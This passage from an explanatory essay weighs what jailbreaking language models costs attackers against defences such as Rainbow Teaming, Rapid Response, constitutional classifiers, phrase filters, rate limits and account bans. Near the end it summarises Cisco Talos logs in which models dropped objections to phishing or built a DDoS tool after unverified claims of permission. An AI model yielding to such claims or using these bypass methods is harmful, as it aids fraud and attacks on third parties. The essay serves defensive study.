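Such an attacker may also be unable to tell which answers are right. Many false alarms are easy to spot. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, human raters most often labelled the flagged responses as explicit refusals. A fluent technical answer with one wrong step is much harder to reject, and Nikolić and colleagues point out that even human graders need considerable expertise to judge such answers. More attempts produce more answers to compare, but if the model consistently gets a fact wrong, the error will appear in all of them.

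Expert checking can cost far more than the search. If an expert charges $100 an hour and takes 15 minutes to check each plausible answer, each check costs $25. If one in four of those answers is correct, finding a correct one costs $100 on average in checking alone, compared with about $3 for the blind search in the earlier example. Premise 4 is strongest for tasks where the attacker can test the answer directly, such as writing a program that either runs or fails, and weakest where the attacker has to trust the answer before acting on it.

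## How defences change the cost

In the earlier example, where one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, a blind search costs about $3 per answer. Defenders can raise that cost by making successes rarer or by limiting how many attempts an attacker can make. Premise 5, that the attacker can keep trying, is mostly about these limits. A limit of 50 attempts only helps if the attacker is unlikely to succeed within 50 attempts, so the two kinds of defence depend on each other.

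### Variants as training data

To train a model to refuse reworded requests, developers need many examples, which people are slow to write. *Rainbow Teaming* (2024) introduced a program that generates them automatically and stores them in a grid. Each row is a subject and each column is a style of attack. For the bookshop's chatbot, the rows might be culprits, motives and final twists, and the columns might be slang, role play and misspellings. The program picks a prompt from the grid, has a language model rewrite it to fit another square, and tries the new version on the target. If a judge model rates the new version higher than the prompt already in that square, it replaces that prompt.

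This avoids a problem that Yu and colleagues had to deal with in their fuzzer, where descendants of a few successful frames could fill the whole collection. One run can produce hundreds of prompts. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), a thesis that describes the method, explains that a model becomes resistant to a wide range of attacks only if its training examples are diverse enough.

The method is more useful to defenders than to attackers because it needs a lot of computation and is unlikely to find a prompt for one specific request, which is usually what an attacker wants. However, people choose the grid's categories in advance, so the program won't search for a style of attack that nobody has listed.

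*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposed that a provider watch its service for successful jailbreaks, have a language model write many imitations of each one, and use the imitations to update its defences. The researchers tested this with six jailbreak strategies on GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, each protected by a classifier that screened prompts. They took one successful example of each strategy and had Llama 3.1 70B write 1,000 imitations of it, aimed at other harmful requests.

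The best of five ways to use the imitations was to train the classifier further on them and on harmless prompts. This lowered the average ASR by 99.6% on new prompts that used the same strategies, and by 93.6% on altered versions of the strategies, such as a cipher absent from the training examples. If these reductions applied equally to every request, the $3 answer would cost about $750 with a strategy the provider had seen and about $47 with an altered version.

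The imitations accounted for much of the improvement. The average ASR over both tests was 12% when the researchers trained the classifier on repeated copies of each strategy's original example, and about 1.3% when they used 1,000 imitations per strategy. The choice of model to write the imitations mattered less, as the ASR was about 40% lower with the strongest model than with the weakest. Refusals of harmless prompts hardly rose, although this is partly because the harmless training examples came from the same collection as the test prompts.

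A defender may gain more than an attacker from 1,000 variants of a known strategy. The attacker gets at most an answer, while the defender gets some protection against every request made the same way. The attacker keeps the advantage with a new strategy, because the provider has no example to imitate until somebody has used it. Peng and colleagues didn't test protection against entirely new strategies, and they accept that a rapid response may come too late if a single answer can do serious harm.

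Providers can still make a jailbreak less valuable by blocking it quickly. Timm and colleagues found universal jailbreaks for Gemini 3.1 Pro at an average cost of $278. At that cost, an attacker who uses one for 1,000 requests pays about 28 cents per request, but about $14 per request if the provider blocks it after 20.

Neuwinger and colleagues used their multilingual templates for training as well as testing. They turned 2,000 WildGuardMix prompts into harmful variants and harmless counterparts in 44 languages, then trained small models to refuse the harmful versions and answer the harmless ones. In a second stage, they sampled pairs of responses from each model and trained it to prefer the better one. The table shows results before and after both stages on variants of the HarmBench requests, which they had excluded from training.

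| Model | Harmful requests answered | Harmless twins refused | School maths problems solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apertus 8B | 10.3% → 1.4% | 10.3% → 6.3% | 63.3% → 51.4% |
| Apertus v1.5 8B | 2.3% → 1.3% | 23.2% → 6.0% | 80.2% → 72.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9% → 2.0% | 4.5% → 5.3% | 84.0% → 68.5% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 21.5% → 2.9% | 2.7% → 19.8% | 83.0% → 76.2% |

All four models gave fewer harmful answers, but their maths scores also fell by 7 to 16 percentage points. The researchers suggest that the general instruction data they mixed in may have partly caused this. Olmo also began to refuse a fifth of the harmless twins. Some of those refusals may be reasonable, since human experts agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels they checked.

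The training also worked in languages it did not include, with gains close to those in the 44 training languages. This is good evidence that the models learned more than a list of wordings. But the researchers made the test prompts with the same template method as the training prompts, so the results don't show how well the models would resist verse or random misspellings.

### Screening prompts and responses

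A safety classifier works regardless of whether the main model refuses. One that screens the bookshop's prompts has to recognise every way of asking who killed the professor, so it faces the same vast number of variants as the chatbot. Screening responses is easier, because the answers vary much less than the questions. However the customer asks, a reply gives away the ending only if it somehow conveys that the niece did it.

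*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes classifiers built at Anthropic to screen both prompts and responses. The researchers write a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden subjects, and have a language model write example prompts and responses for each. They then expand this set by paraphrasing and translating the examples and by adding known jailbreaks. Using more kinds of changes generally made the classifiers more accurate, so defenders also benefit from variants that are easy to generate.

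The response classifier scores the text after each token and can stop the reply partway through. In a test with 10,000 responses to jailbreak attempts, it stopped 117 of them only after the model had written something harmful.

Sharma and colleagues also tested the classifiers on prompts altered in ways that they had left out of the training data. The response classifiers did even better on these than on the familiar kinds of prompt. One reason the researchers suggest is that an unfamiliar prompt can still lead to a familiar kind of response. Another is that the unfamiliar jailbreaks were more likely to damage the model's answers, which may have made the answers look more suspicious.

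Response screening can fail when the meaning of a reply depends on the prompt. For example, a customer could number the suspects from 1 to 6 and ask the chatbot to reply only with the murderer's number. The reply "4" gives away the ending, but a classifier that receives only the reply cannot detect this. The prompt classifier has to catch such requests, so the defence again becomes somewhat sensitive to wording.

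Sharma and colleagues compared the layers of defence on a sample of prompts from people who had tried to break the system. With the model's safety training alone, 14% of the prompts got through. Adding a prompt classifier lowered this to 2%, and adding a response classifier as well lowered it to 0.5%. Even a version of the model without safety training gave a harmful answer to only 16%, probably because many participants, like automated tools, had changed the question so much that it no longer asked for the harmful information.

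### What it took to break the classifiers

The sample came from a bounty programme in which Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They submitted 113 reports, and Anthropic paid $95,000 for partial successes. No report answered all ten questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. The number of successful reports ranged from 4 for the hardest question to more than 30 for the easiest.

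The system in that programme refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which would have made it impractical as a product. Sharma and colleagues therefore built a more selective version, focused on chemical weapons, and tested it with automated jailbreak attempts. Under 5% of these attempts succeeded, compared with 86% against the model without classifiers. The new version refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations, though the increase was larger for harmless chemistry questions, and it added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model.

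If every attempt has the same chance of working, a fall in the success rate from 86% to 5% only raises the average number of attempts per success from just over 1 to about 20. An attacker could easily make that many. How often people can break a system when they are free to invent new methods matters more.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, measured this for four versions of the system. They first replaced the separate classifiers with one that screens the response together with the prompt, so that a response such as "4" can be judged in context. This took more compute, so they next had a lighter classifier screen every exchange and pass only suspicious ones to a better classifier. In the final version, the first stage is a probe, a simple calculation on the hidden states that the main model has already produced. It adds almost no compute and sends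 about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage.

The table counts serious bypasses, meaning methods that got answers to more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. Computing costs are relative to the first version's classifiers, not to the model they protect.

| Version | Attempts | Serious bypasses | Attempts per bypass | Ordinary traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
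| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 53,000 | 0.073% | 100% |
| One classifier for both together | 226,000 | 2 | 113,000 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 114,000 | 0.036% | 28% |
| Two stages with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

Participants spent about 1,736 hours on the final version, for bounties of up to $35,000. The one serious bypass took 30 hours to find, and nobody found a method that got the model to answer all eight questions. One bypass is too few to estimate the rate precisely. At the first version's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 serious bypasses on average, but would produce one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The fall in computing cost and the low refusal rate are much more certain than the gain in robustness over earlier versions.

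Experts outside the bounty programme have also found universal jailbreaks for the earlier two-stage version of the classifiers, using automated tools and considerable effort.

The participants averaged about 114 attempts an hour on the final version, so some of them probably used scripts. At $3 per 1,000 attempts, as in the earlier example, all 198,000 would cost about $600. That is cheap for a serious bypass, though random variants might need far more attempts than these participants did. Classifiers therefore hinder attackers more by requiring skilled labour and creating a record of blocked prompts than by adding to the price of target calls.

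Defences can also make a successful jailbreak less useful. Cunningham and colleagues tested two methods of getting past the older classifiers on hard science questions. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one method and to 32% with the other. The researchers warn against relying on this effect, because the large difference suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy less.

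### Filters that match phrases

Many products use much simpler filters, which look for phrases typical of known jailbreaks. *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (Maiorano, 2026) tested a filter with eight such patterns. No attack from a fixed set of six jailbreak prompts got past it, but it blocked only four of the 20 prompts (20%) in a larger set. Gemini 2.5 Flash then paraphrased each of the 20 prompts five times, and the filter blocked 5% of the paraphrases. For prompts that tried to make a chatbot reveal its system prompt, the filter blocked two of eight originals and none of 40 paraphrases.

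These samples are small, and five paraphrases of one prompt are not five independent tests. Maiorano checked only 15 of the experiment's 300 paraphrases for a change of meaning. Still, the direction of the result is hardly surprising, since Gemini was told to avoid the original trigger words. The drop from the six-prompt test to the 20-prompt test is at least as important, because it happened before any paraphrasing, and a company that had run only the first test would have thought its filter was perfect.

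Most of the targets were simple programs that imitated a chatbot. Maiorano also put a similar filter in front of a real model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and found that the model's own safety training blocked nothing that the filter had let through. This is weak evidence about the model, because the test counted a reply as a refusal only if it contained a particular phrase.

Peng and colleagues found a similar weakness in automatically written text patterns. The patterns worked well against new prompts like those they were derived from, but they lost more effectiveness than the trained classifier when attack strategies were altered. A classifier trained on thousands of paraphrases is much better suited than text patterns to defending against an attacker who can produce thousands more.

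Another of Maiorano's defences was a limit of five requests a second, which doesn't depend on a prompt's wording. In an early run, it blocked 98 to 100% of the prompts, both originals and paraphrases, because the test program was sending them too quickly. When Maiorano slowed the program down, the limit blocked none of them.

### Limits on attempts

With a limit of five requests a second, someone running a Best-of-N attack could still make 10,000 attempts in 33 minutes. A limit of 100 prompts a day would stretch the same search to 100 days, but it would also frustrate customers who use the model heavily for ordinary work.

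Providers can be more selective if they look at what an account sends as well as how much. Few customers have an honest reason to send 1,000 versions of one forbidden request. The embedding models described earlier can group prompts on the same topic even when their wording differs. They often miss a reversal of meaning, but this matters less here because the provider only needs to notice that an account keeps returning to the same subject. Attackers will find this grouping hard to avoid, since a variant has to stay close in meaning to the original request to be useful.

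The provider can then close an account after a certain number of flagged prompts. Suppose it does so after k flags, and each failed attempt has a probability f of being flagged. The account lasts for about k/f attempts on average. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success before the ban is

1 − (q / (p + q))^k, where q = f(1 − p).

The table shows this chance for p = 0.001, with the average number of attempts before a ban in brackets.

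| Failed attempts flagged | Ban after 1 flag | Ban after 5 flags | Ban after 20 flags |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 9% (100) | 38% (500) | 85% (2,000) |
| 10% | 1% (10) | 5% (50) | 18% (200) |
| 50% | 0.2% (2) | 1% (10) | 4% (40) |

Without a limit, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success. If the provider flags one failed attempt in ten and bans the account after five flags, the attacker gets about 50 attempts and a 5% chance of success. The classifier doesn't have to catch every attempt, because each new one improves the attacker's odds but also gives the classifier another chance to flag the account.

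A strict ban can hurt honest users, depending on how often the classifier flags harmless prompts. Suppose customers each send 1,000 harmless prompts a month and lose their accounts after five flags in a month. If the classifier wrongly flags 0.05% of prompts, which was the refusal rate of Cunningham and colleagues' final version, about one in 6,000 of these customers would lose their account each month. At 0.38%, the increase in refusals that Sharma and colleagues reported, a third of them would. In practice the false flags would fall mostly on people such as chemistry teachers, whose ordinary work resembles what the classifier is meant to detect. The drop in refusal rates between 2025 and 2026 therefore also makes account bans more practical.

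Attackers can respond by using more accounts. With a 5% chance of success per account, they need about 21 on average. If each costs $5 to replace, the price of an answer rises from $3 to just over $100. If p is 0.00001, the search takes about 2,000 accounts and costs about $10,000, compared with $300 without bans. Checking identities and linking accounts that send similar prompts would raise the price further. Some attackers may avoid paying for accounts. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that some of the people whose activity Cisco examined appeared to be using compromised company accounts and access tokens. In such cases, a ban blocks the victim's account, and the attacker loses only the stolen credentials.

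None of these limits applies to an open-weight model running on the attacker's own computer, where no provider can count attempts. The attacker can also cheaply remove the model's refusals instead of looking for a jailbreak. For these models, premise 5 holds almost completely, and the main remaining protection is the limits of the model's knowledge and abilities. Open-weight models can also weaken the limits on commercial models, because an attacker can search for jailbreaks on an open-weight model and send only the successful prompts to a commercial one, as Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues did.

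### What attackers do in practice

*Keep going bro you've got this*, published on 4 August 2026 by Cisco's security research group, Talos, analyses prompt logs that criminals and other hackers left behind. The researchers report that most of the time, the user simply claimed to have permission and the model complied. Users commonly said they owned the equipment, were taking part in a hacking competition, or were looking for bugs in return for a legitimate reward. The researchers found no sophisticated encoding or other elaborate tricks.

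In the terms used here, these claims are new frames. People wrote them by hand and used them with little or no searching. When a model objected, they usually argued with it. The operator of a bulk email scheme asked whether the campaign was legal, and the model replied that it was close to phishing. The operator then claimed, without evidence, that the recipients were former customers of the same company, and the model withdrew its objection. In another case, a model kept resisting someone building a tool to overwhelm websites with traffic, but it had already written the basic tool.

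The logs also show that some models refused to continue without proof of permission. One attacker spent a long time trying to persuade a model that had refused, then switched to an uncensored one, which did the work. Cisco Talos found one group that did pay attention to wording and instructed its software agents with neutral verbs instead of openly hostile ones. Sorokoletova and colleagues tested a similar method, removing trigger words.

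If a claim of permission works 30% of the time, five tries give an 83% chance of success, so an attacker doesn't need a program that can generate 10,000 variants. Automation would therefore save attackers little on the kind of request in these logs. It is more likely to matter when each attempt is very unlikely to work, as with weapons questions on a model with good classifiers. But providers also have the most reason to count attempts and close accounts over such requests, and novices would find it hardest to tell whether the answers were correct.

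The logs are not a representative sample. According to Axios, Cisco found them because the attackers exposed them online by mistake, so careful attackers are probably missing. Many came from ordinary coding assistants, and a custom program that sends variants straight to a provider might not leave that kind of log. Cisco Talos gives no figures for how often each method worked. The analysis shows that simple claims are often enough for hacking tasks, but not that automated searches are rare.

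Response screening can't establish whether a user is allowed to receive an answer. This doesn't matter for chemical weapon instructions, which a classifier can block regardless of who asked because almost nobody should receive them. But a security tester and a criminal may ask for the same program, and only the tester has permission to use it. The bookshop's chatbot would have the same problem if staff were allowed to know the endings, because a customer could claim to work there and the chatbot couldn't verify the claim from the prompt or the answer. The shop would have to check who was asking, for example by giving its staff a separate login.
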